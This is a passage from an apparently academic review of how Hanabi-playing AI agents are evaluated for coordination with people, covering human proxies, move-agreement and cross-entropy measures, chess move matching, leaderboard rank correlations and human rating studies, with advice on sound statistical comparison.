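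A further experiment varied λ. With λ at zero, the agent began as a copy of a clone and learned to score well with itself, but it played badly with the clone and matched only 33 per cent of human moves, against the clone's 67 per cent. Its cross-entropy was about 16 times the clone's, probably in part because it was overconfident, as its training did not reward realistic probabilities. With λ at 0.13, the agent had the best average score, 23.4, and matched 60 per cent of human moves. With λ at 0.7, it matched 67 per cent but lost all its lives in about 2 per cent of games, so a designer who wants a competent proxy has to give up some agreement with human moves.

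Finally, they went through one game between proxies move by move and judged that 88 per cent of the moves followed the community's conventions. Three of the eight failures were a player repeatedly ignoring the same hint to play a blue 3. They describe most of the errors as confusions between conventions that a person might also make. This is the only direct check of conventions, but it covers one game, and many of the successes were moves such as playing a card already known to be playable.

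### What the checks leave open

Matching summary rates is weak evidence of shared conventions. A proxy that gave a colour hint wherever people would give a rank hint, and the reverse, would hint as often as people do. Its partner could know just as many attributes of each card, but a person would misread its hints. Top-1 agreement would detect this mismatch, but it cannot show whether the 37 per cent of moves on which the real proxies and people differ are harmless variety or misunderstandings.

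The tests that paired proxies with clones don't settle this either, because both learned from the same games and may share the same mistakes. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation would be games between the proxies and people, which they leave to future work.

An earlier experiment shows why agents should also be tested with people. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, a clone trained on about 235,000 games from BoardGameArena matched 63.6 per cent of human moves. An agent trained as a best response to this clone averaged 23.2 points with it, but 16.7 with 56 people. Some of the gap is due to the people's skill, since 19 of them were beginners or newcomers. But the 14 who called themselves experts averaged only 16.9 with the agent, compared with 23.1 with other experts. The paper suggests that such an agent can learn tricks that work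 only because the clone's response to unfamiliar conventions is undefined. The AH2AC2 proxies had extra training to make them more robust, which should reduce this problem, but measuring the reduction would require games with human partners.

An agreement rate reveals little about whose conventions a clone has learned. Both sets of researchers report about 63 per cent, each for players from their own site, but the two populations are clearly different. The BoardGameArena games averaged 15.9 points and the hanab.live games 23.1. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that their data still contain varied styles, because players mix and adapt the taught conventions. That is a fair point about variety within the community, but it doesn't make the proxies a substitute for casual players, whom *The Convention Gap* says the platform does not represent. Scoring each clone on the other site's games would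 show how far its agreement carries over.

The 1,858 two-player games that AH2AC2 makes public are an even narrower sample. Fukushima and Puphal point out that they were selected by score. The lowest score among them is 13, while scores in the full collection go down to 1, so a comparison with the public games leaves out the games in which partners misunderstood each other worst.

Human proxies in other games are often trained on far less data. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains clones of Overcooked players on 9 to 14 recorded games per kitchen. It trains the separate clones used for evaluation on only 3 to 5.

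### Turns that test no convention

On many turns in Hanabi, any competent player would make the same move. The agent trained with λ at zero could not work with the clone, yet it still matched 33 per cent of human moves. Some of those matches may be because it started as a clone, but this figure is a more realistic baseline for agreement without shared conventions than the 5 per cent expected from guessing.

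The most distinctive human conventions also come up rarely. In the finesse, as the hanab.live community calls it, a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different card. Fukushima and Puphal counted the plays that came straight after a hint about some other card, the situation in which a finesse can occur. Such plays made up about 4 per cent of plays in one collection of human games and 2 per cent in the public AH2AC2 games. Players in the AH2AC2 games play a card on a little over a third of their turns, so these plays occur on roughly one turn in 150. Clones tend to lose conventions like the finesse, but an agent that got every one of these plays wrong would lose less than a percentage point of top-1 agreement.

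#### Evidence from chess

Researchers have measured agreement on a much larger scale in chess, where they call it move matching. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the first version of Maia matched at best just over 52 per cent of human moves, far more than Stockfish or Leela, and it tended to match fewer when allowed to search ahead. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia's successor, Maia-3, matched 57.1 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original Maia and 53.7 per cent for GPT-3.5, a general language model, on the same test. According to *Matilda* (2026), the Go program KataGo has a network that imitates human players in the same way.

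Chess has no partners, so a high score for matching human moves is evidence that an agent can imitate people, but not that it can coordinate with them. The chess studies are still useful because they cover enough positions to show variation that an average would hide.

Monroe and colleagues' test leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which a program can easily memorise, and all positions after a player first has less than 30 seconds left. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept the positions played under time pressure and trained two nearly identical models, one of which was given the clock time as input. Over almost 1.5 million positions, the model with the clock matched 56.2 per cent of the players' moves and the other matched 55.5 per cent. In the 3 per cent of positions where players had used more than 95 per cent of their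 starting time, the gap was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 overall.

The two models differed more in how often they blundered than in how often they matched human moves. In a separate set of positions played under time pressure, people blundered 11.6 per cent of the time, the model given the clock time 11.4 per cent and the model without it 9.5 per cent. Judged only by their overall averages, the two models would have seemed almost equally human.

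A Hanabi researcher can select in advance the positions where rival conventions prescribe different moves, then report agreement between the agent's moves and human players' moves separately for those positions. Turns from the same game resemble each other, so error estimates should treat each game, not each turn, as the independent unit.

### When several moves are human

A record contains one person's move, though another person might have made a different one. As in one-shot games, the most popular move's share is therefore a ceiling on top-1 agreement. Cross-entropy is also limited, because if players split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over three moves, even an agent that knew these shares exactly would have an average loss of 1.03 nats. Hanabi positions hardly ever repeat, so the agreement ceiling cannot be calculated from the records. A researcher can estimate it by showing a sample of the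 positions to several other players from the same community. If an agent matched 63 per cent of the recorded moves, that would be impressive if two players agreed on 60 per cent of those positions, but poor if they agreed on 90 per cent.

Some of this variation comes from stable differences between people. *Matilda* describes earlier work in which adapting Maia to one player raised its agreement by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 of that player's games.

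Top-*k* agreement partly allows for variety, but it also treats moves that nobody would consider equivalent as matches. If an agent ranks "play the red card" first and "discard the red card" second, the top-2 score counts a match whichever of the two the human chose.

Another option is to compare the overall mix of moves. Sogliuzzo and colleagues adapted Maia-2 to imitate 16 chess champions, then added a search. The search cut top-1 agreement from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent, but it brought the model's overall mix of moves closer to the champions'. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two fell from 0.141 to 0.101, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

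Agreement is the more relevant of the two for conventions, because a convention ties a move to a situation. Sogliuzzo and colleagues sorted all the moves into cells on a coarse map and compared how full the cells were, so a model could do well by making the right kinds of moves at the wrong times. They also caution that the search may have smoothed the distribution without making the style more faithful.

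### Histories the agent did not create

During a replay, the person's move replaces the agent's on every turn, so the replay doesn't show what the agent's own choices would lead to. Suppose an agent would hint red to mean "save this card". The replay counts one disagreement and continues with the person's hint instead. If a human partner would have taken the agent's hint to mean "play" and lost a life, the replay doesn't show it.

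Replaying human games can also underrate an agent whose conventions work well. If the agent would have discarded a card on turn 5 but the human player kept it, the agent has to choose its move on turn 9 with that card still in its hand, partway through a plan it would not have started. An agent trained only on its own games may never have seen such a position, so its move there is a poor guide to how it normally plays.

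The AH2AC2 clones show that an agent can predict human moves well and still play badly. They matched human moves slightly better than the finished proxies did, but the three-player clones lost all their lives in at least two thirds of their games with copies of themselves. On the challenge's two-player leaderboard, the entry that predicted human moves best was the worst partner. Robots have a similar problem. In *WorldToken* (2026), policies that predicted recorded actions more accurately usually also completed more tasks, but giving a policy ten past steps instead of five reduced both its prediction error and its success rate. The paper explains that a small error can change what the robot sees and touches from then on.

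A researcher can address this by starting live games from recorded positions. The agent makes its own move, and a person who has seen the same history plays as its partner for the next few turns. These short games need far fewer volunteers than full games would, because the researcher can start each one just before a hint that people and the agent are likely to interpret differently.

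## How the ranking of agents changes with the measure

Even an imperfect measure is useful if it puts agents in the right order. Someone choosing between two Hanabi partners only needs to know which one better fits the conventions people expect. Different measures sometimes rank agents in the same order and sometimes in opposite orders. Most studies compare so few agents that it is hard to tell which result is typical.

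### The AH2AC2 leaderboard

In the AH2AC2 challenge, each agent plays 1,000 Hanabi games with the human proxies. Its designers can also have it predict people's moves in games it has never seen, and these predictions are scored by cross-entropy. Dizdarević and colleagues report both results for seven two-player agents, and an announcement by AH2AC2 lists the same figures. Other teams can add entries online, so the ranking may change.

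Three of the agents learned from the small public set of human games: a clone, a best response to a clone, and a clone improved by the same kind of self-play that produced the proxies. The other four used no human data. One of them was made with fictitious co-play, which trains a best response to a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Cross-entropy | Rank by mean | Rank by cross-entropy |
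|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 2 | 6 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 3 | 4 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 4 | 5 |
| Improved clone | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 5 | 2 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6 | 7 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 7 | 1 |

The clone predicts people best and plays worst. The best response to a clone is the second-best partner but only sixth at prediction. If *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks and *n* is the number of agents, Spearman's rank correlation is

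ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The squared differences, from the top of the table down, are 4, 16, 1, 1, 9, 1 and 36, which add up to 68, so ρ is 1 − 408/336 = −0.21. Kendall's correlation instead compares the agents in pairs. Of the 21 pairs, 9 are in the same order under both measures and 12 are in opposite orders, so the correlation is (9 − 12)/21 = −0.14.

Seven agents are too few to conclude from the negative correlation that agents that predict people better tend to play worse with them. If the two measures were unrelated, Spearman's correlation would still be at least this far from zero about two times in three, and it would have to reach 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The correlation also depends heavily on single agents. It is +0.26 without the clone and −0.60 without the plain self-play agent. Among the six three-player agents that have both results,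 it is −0.14 with the clone and +0.50 without it.

The clone came last partly because it had so little data, since clones trained on the full collection did far better, at least with copies of themselves. The best response came sixth partly because cross-entropy heavily penalizes overconfidence. A best response to a clone trained on the full collection scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies score with each other, but its cross-entropy was 5.00, nearly six times that of the clone at the bottom of the table. Dizdarević and colleagues note that playing compatibly with people does not guarantee accurate prediction.

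The best response may also rank second partly because the proxies began as clones themselves. In the BoardGameArena experiment, a best response did much better with its clone than with people.

#### Mean or median

Fictitious co-play is just ahead of Other-Play by mean score, but Other-Play is ahead by median, 19 to 16. At least half of Other-Play's games scored 19 or more, so the worse half averaged at most 8.8 points if the overall mean is 13.91. Other-Play seems to coordinate well with the proxies in most games and fail badly in the rest, and the median does not reflect how bad those failures are.

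The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but the published figures show that the mean scores of Other-Play and fictitious co-play are effectively tied. A mean and a median are never more than one standard deviation apart, so the standard deviation is at least 5.1 points for Other-Play and at least 2.0 for fictitious co-play. With 1,000 games each, the standard error of the difference between their means is at least 0.17, which is larger than the difference itself, 0.10. Every other gap between neighbours in the ranking is more than two standard errors, even if the scores varied as much as a scale from 0 to 25 allows.

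These standard errors cover only random variation between games. A second training run of the same method might score differently, and Dizdarević and colleagues trained the plain self-play and fictitious co-play agents only once. They trained three versions of each of the three agents that used human data, and entered the version with the lowest cross-entropy on a validation set. The versions differed little on that set, but the one that predicts people best may not play best with them.

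### What people thought of eight Hanabi agents

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* reports the largest comparison with real people, with 241 participants. Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each agent didn't count. Participants did not know which agents they were playing with.

After each set, participants rated eight statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating. The six statements covered teamwork, trust, predictability, how well the person understood the agent's intentions, how well the agent understood the person's, and how well the team would do in future. The rating therefore mixes legibility and predictability with expected performance.

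The researchers also had a larger pool of AIs play each other, with 125 games per pairing. The table gives average scores for the eight agents that people played with. HolmesBot, like SmartBot, follows hand-written rules.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With unrelated AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 14.8 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 |
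| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| Random legal moves | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Other-Play and Any-Play did best with unrelated AIs, but the off-belief agents scored higher with people. People also gave the off-belief agents some of the highest ratings, and gave Other-Play and Any-Play low ones. On the AH2AC2 leaderboard, too, off-belief learning beats Other-Play by 7 points. Given the off-belief agents' high ratings, people evidently don't object to learned agents as such, a question that the 2021 comparison of Other-Play with SmartBot had left open.

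The choice of agents for the pool may explain this. Several of the learned agents were variants of one another, and some shared an extra training task with Other-Play and Any-Play, so those two may have suited that pool. The researchers acknowledge that a different pool could have produced a stronger or weaker link with the ratings.

The ranking may also depend on who played. Only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7. People who know no conventions probably read hints literally, which suits off-belief level 1, an agent whose hints convey little beyond their literal meaning. Members of the hanab.live community might rank the agents differently.

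#### Questionable moves

Participants could also press a button to flag their partner's last move as questionable, a word the researchers deliberately left undefined. The agent had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable in 43 per cent of the plays people flagged, and that it was playable in 13 per cent of the discards they flagged. In games between AIs, every agent except the random one made each of these blunders on about 1 per cent of turns or less, so people seem to notice them.

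The researchers suggest that blunders of the first kind help explain the low ratings of Other-Play and Any-Play. This seems doubtful, because those two made them on 1.2 per cent of turns in AI games, close to the 1.0 per cent for the well-liked off-belief agents at levels 2 and 4.

More than half of the clicks after a play, and most of the clicks after a discard, were for something other than these blunders. Some may have been for bad luck, but others were probably for broken conventions, such as discarding a card that the person had just hinted at. Sorting the clicks by convention would show how many times each agent broke people's expectations, as recorded during play rather than from memory.

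### Hundreds of people, eight agents

The researchers then correlated the teamwork rating with 11 measures of the agents. One of these, instantaneous coordination, is the mutual information between a player's move and the partner's next move, or how much knowing the first helps predict the second. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
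|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Score with unrelated AIs | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| Variety of moves | −0.086 | 0.301 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.332 | 0.058 |

The paper concludes that an agent's scores with other AIs can predict its rating better than its score with people does, and that instantaneous coordination predicts it better still. The data are weaker than they look. The 241 participants gave 482 ratings, but every measure except the score with people comes from games between AIs and has a single value per agent, which leaves only eight distinct values per measure, or seven without the random agent.

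Adding participants makes each agent's average rating more precise but doesn't increase the number of agents. Suppose 10 per cent of the variation in ratings comes from differences between agents that a measure does not capture. With about 60 ratings per agent, the variance is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9 times what it would be with independent ratings, so the 482 ratings are equivalent to about 70 independent ones. Ten times as many participants would raise that only to about 79. The paper's significance tests treat the ratings as independent, so its *p*-values are too small.

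The correlations are also hard to compare with one another. If a measure has one value per agent, its correlation with individual ratings is

r = η × r<sub>agents</sub>,

where r<sub>agents</sub> is its correlation with the agents' average ratings and η² is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between agents. Nothing measured only in AI games can have an r above η, however well it orders the agents. If η² is 0.25, even a perfect predictor of the average ratings has an r of 0.5. Small correlations here don't by themselves mean that a measure ranks agents badly.

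The formula also limits how strongly the weaker measures can correlate with the seven average ratings. Without the random agent, η must be at least 0.332, because instantaneous coordination reached that value. The correlation is therefore at most 0.047/0.332 = 0.14 for the score with unrelated AIs and 0.51 for the score with a copy. With seven agents, a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be significant, even before correcting for testing many measures.

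The score with people is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it comes from the few games each participant played, while the AI scores are averages over a great many games. If only half of the variation in those short-run scores reflected lasting differences, a true correlation of 0.50 would shrink to 0.50 × √0.5 = 0.35. A fairer test would use each agent's average score with people, which would also have just eight values. Instantaneous coordination, by contrast, has an advantage because the researchers fitted a parabola to it and straight lines to everything else. They chose the parabola on the reasonable theory that too little and too much coordination are both bad, but its extra parameter can improve the fit a lot when there are only seven or eight points.

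Removing the random agent completely changes several results. When it is included, people appear to like agents that play cards known to be unplayable. The random agent, which people like least, rarely makes this mistake because it loses so fast that it seldom learns which of its cards are unplayable. HolmesBot has a similar problem, and when both agents are left out, the correlation between making this mistake and being liked becomes negative.

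In the paper, a 1 percentage point rise in discards of cards known to be playable goes with a 9-point fall in the teamwork rating, about a quarter of the scale. Without the random agent, the rate of such discards ranges only from 0 to 0.5 per cent, so a 1-point rise is twice the range of the data. SmartBot made this mistake on 0.4 per cent of its turns. At about 33 turns a game, that is roughly one mistake every eight games, so many participants would never have seen it. The correlation probably reflects some other difference between the agents.

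### Studies that rank agents by score and by another measure

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people work with an AI to catch moving targets on a screen. The targets had different values, and only one player could catch each. Each person tried two of five agents that used the same planning method. The "Ignorant" agent ignored what the person was chasing. The "Omit" agent left alone any target the person was about to catch, and the "Bottom-Feeder" agent also favoured low-value targets.

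When targets were scarce, teams with Ignorant scored the most, and teams with Omit scored almost as much. But people chose Ignorant in only 20 per cent of its comparisons and Omit in 65 per cent, and when they had played with both, 82 per cent preferred Omit. When targets were plentiful, teams with Omit scored slightly more, though not by enough to show a real difference, and 71 per cent preferred Omit to Ignorant. People therefore strongly preferred Omit even though the two agents' teams scored about the same. Bottom-Feeder may be a clearer case of the ranking reversing between score and preference. With scarce targets, people chose it more often than any other agent, although its teams scored less than those with Ignorant or Omit.

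The five agents' ratings for "I understood the bot's intentions" did not differ, so a researcher who measured only legibility would have ranked them equally. People apparently understood that Ignorant was going after their targets and disliked it for that. Someone who has clicked on a target presumably expects a partner to leave it alone, so this dislike may partly reflect a broken convention. It may also reflect a wish to contribute, since people favoured agents whose scores were close to their own.

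In several Overcooked studies, by contrast, the same agent comes first on every measure. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people played with six agents in random order. The paper's new agent, CECP, scored highest with them, and they rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the agent using their own method had the highest score and fluency rating, and bumped into people least often per delivery.

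*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested three agents with 119 people. The new agent had the highest team score, and people rated it above an ordinary best-response agent on fluency and trust. Its team score was significantly higher than the third agent's, but the paper reports no significant difference between these two agents in fluency or trust.

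Each of these studies introduced the agent that won, and its designers chose opponents that it could beat. Skill alone could explain why the measures agree, as with PIP, which also led on every measure.

The same method can also come first on two measures while the order of the others changes. Kang and colleagues' own method came first in cross-play in all four kitchens they tabulate, and first in self-play in three. Yet across the seven methods, the Spearman correlation between the self-play and cross-play rankings was only 0.07 to 0.32, depending on the kitchen. This was mainly because plain self-play agents ranked first or second with copies of themselves but fifth or last with unfamiliar partners.

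### Comparing rankings soundly

Two measures reverse the ranking of two agents only if both clearly separate the agents, in opposite directions. This seems to happen with the clone and the best response on the AH2AC2 leaderboard. The best response has the higher mean score (19.41 against 2.12), but the clone has the better cross-entropy (0.86 against 10.82, where lower is better). Often only one measure separates the agents. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, for example, adding a reward for teamwork to three training methods made the agents rely on each other more, but their task performance stayed the same.

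Some first places are also statistical ties. On the three-player AH2AC2 leaderboard, the language model DeepSeek-R1 ranks first with a mean of 14.62 points when its prompt includes the human conventions, ahead of the improved clone with 14.03. But DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games, and the gap between its mean and its median of 18 implies a standard error of at least 0.34. Its lead of 0.59 is therefore less than two standard errors.

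Failing to find a difference doesn't prove a tie either, because the study may be too small. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say one point in Hanabi, and call two agents tied only if the whole interval for their difference lies within that margin.

#### Putting intervals on ranks

Resampling shows how far chance could have changed a ranking. The researcher draws participants at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, keeping each person's games and ratings together. They then rank the agents in the new sample, and repeat both steps thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95 per cent of an agent's ranks is the interval for its rank.

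When the partners are programs, the researcher resamples games instead, along with training runs if there are several. The same method works for the rankings in *CooT* (2025), an Overcooked study in which participants drag the agents into order from best to worst.

Other-Play and fictitious co-play are tied on the AH2AC2 leaderboard. The limits on the standard error imply that Other-Play would overtake fictitious co-play by mean score in 28 to 43 per cent of resamples, so each agent's rank interval would include both third and fourth place.

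Leaving out one agent at a time gives some idea of how the result would change with different agents, which resampling people and games does not show. Doing this for AH2AC2 gave correlations between −0.60 and +0.26. If the conclusion depends on one agent, the researcher should name that agent.

#### Noise and shared luck

Noise makes two rankings look less alike than they are. A researcher can estimate this effect by randomly splitting the participants in half and correlating the two halves' score rankings, then doing the same for ratings. If both correlations are 0.6, two measures that agree perfectly about the agents would correlate at only about 0.6 in samples of that size, so an observed correlation of 0.5 would be strong agreement.

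Luck can also make the rankings by score and by rating look more alike than they are. If an agent happens to get easy decks, its team scores more and people may rate it higher. Taking the scores from one half of the participants and the ratings from the other half removes this effect, provided the two halves play different decks.

#### Varying skill and conventions separately

To test whether a ranking reflects skill or conventions, a researcher can build four versions of a Hanabi agent. Two follow people's conventions. The other two learn through self-play, with nothing in training to encourage human-like play, until they score as well with copies of themselves as the first two do. The researcher then makes one agent of each kind occasionally discard a random card. The figures below are invented. The last column shows how accurately people predict moves that depend on a convention.

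| Conventions | Random discards | Score with people | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | no | 20 | 72% |
| Familiar | yes | 13 | 70% |
| Unfamiliar | no | 15 | 35% |
| Unfamiliar | yes | 9 | 34% |

The careless agent with familiar conventions ranks below the careful agent with unfamiliar ones on score but far above it on prediction. If the researcher halved the number of random discards, the careless agent might score 17 and rank higher on score too, although neither agent's conventions would have changed.
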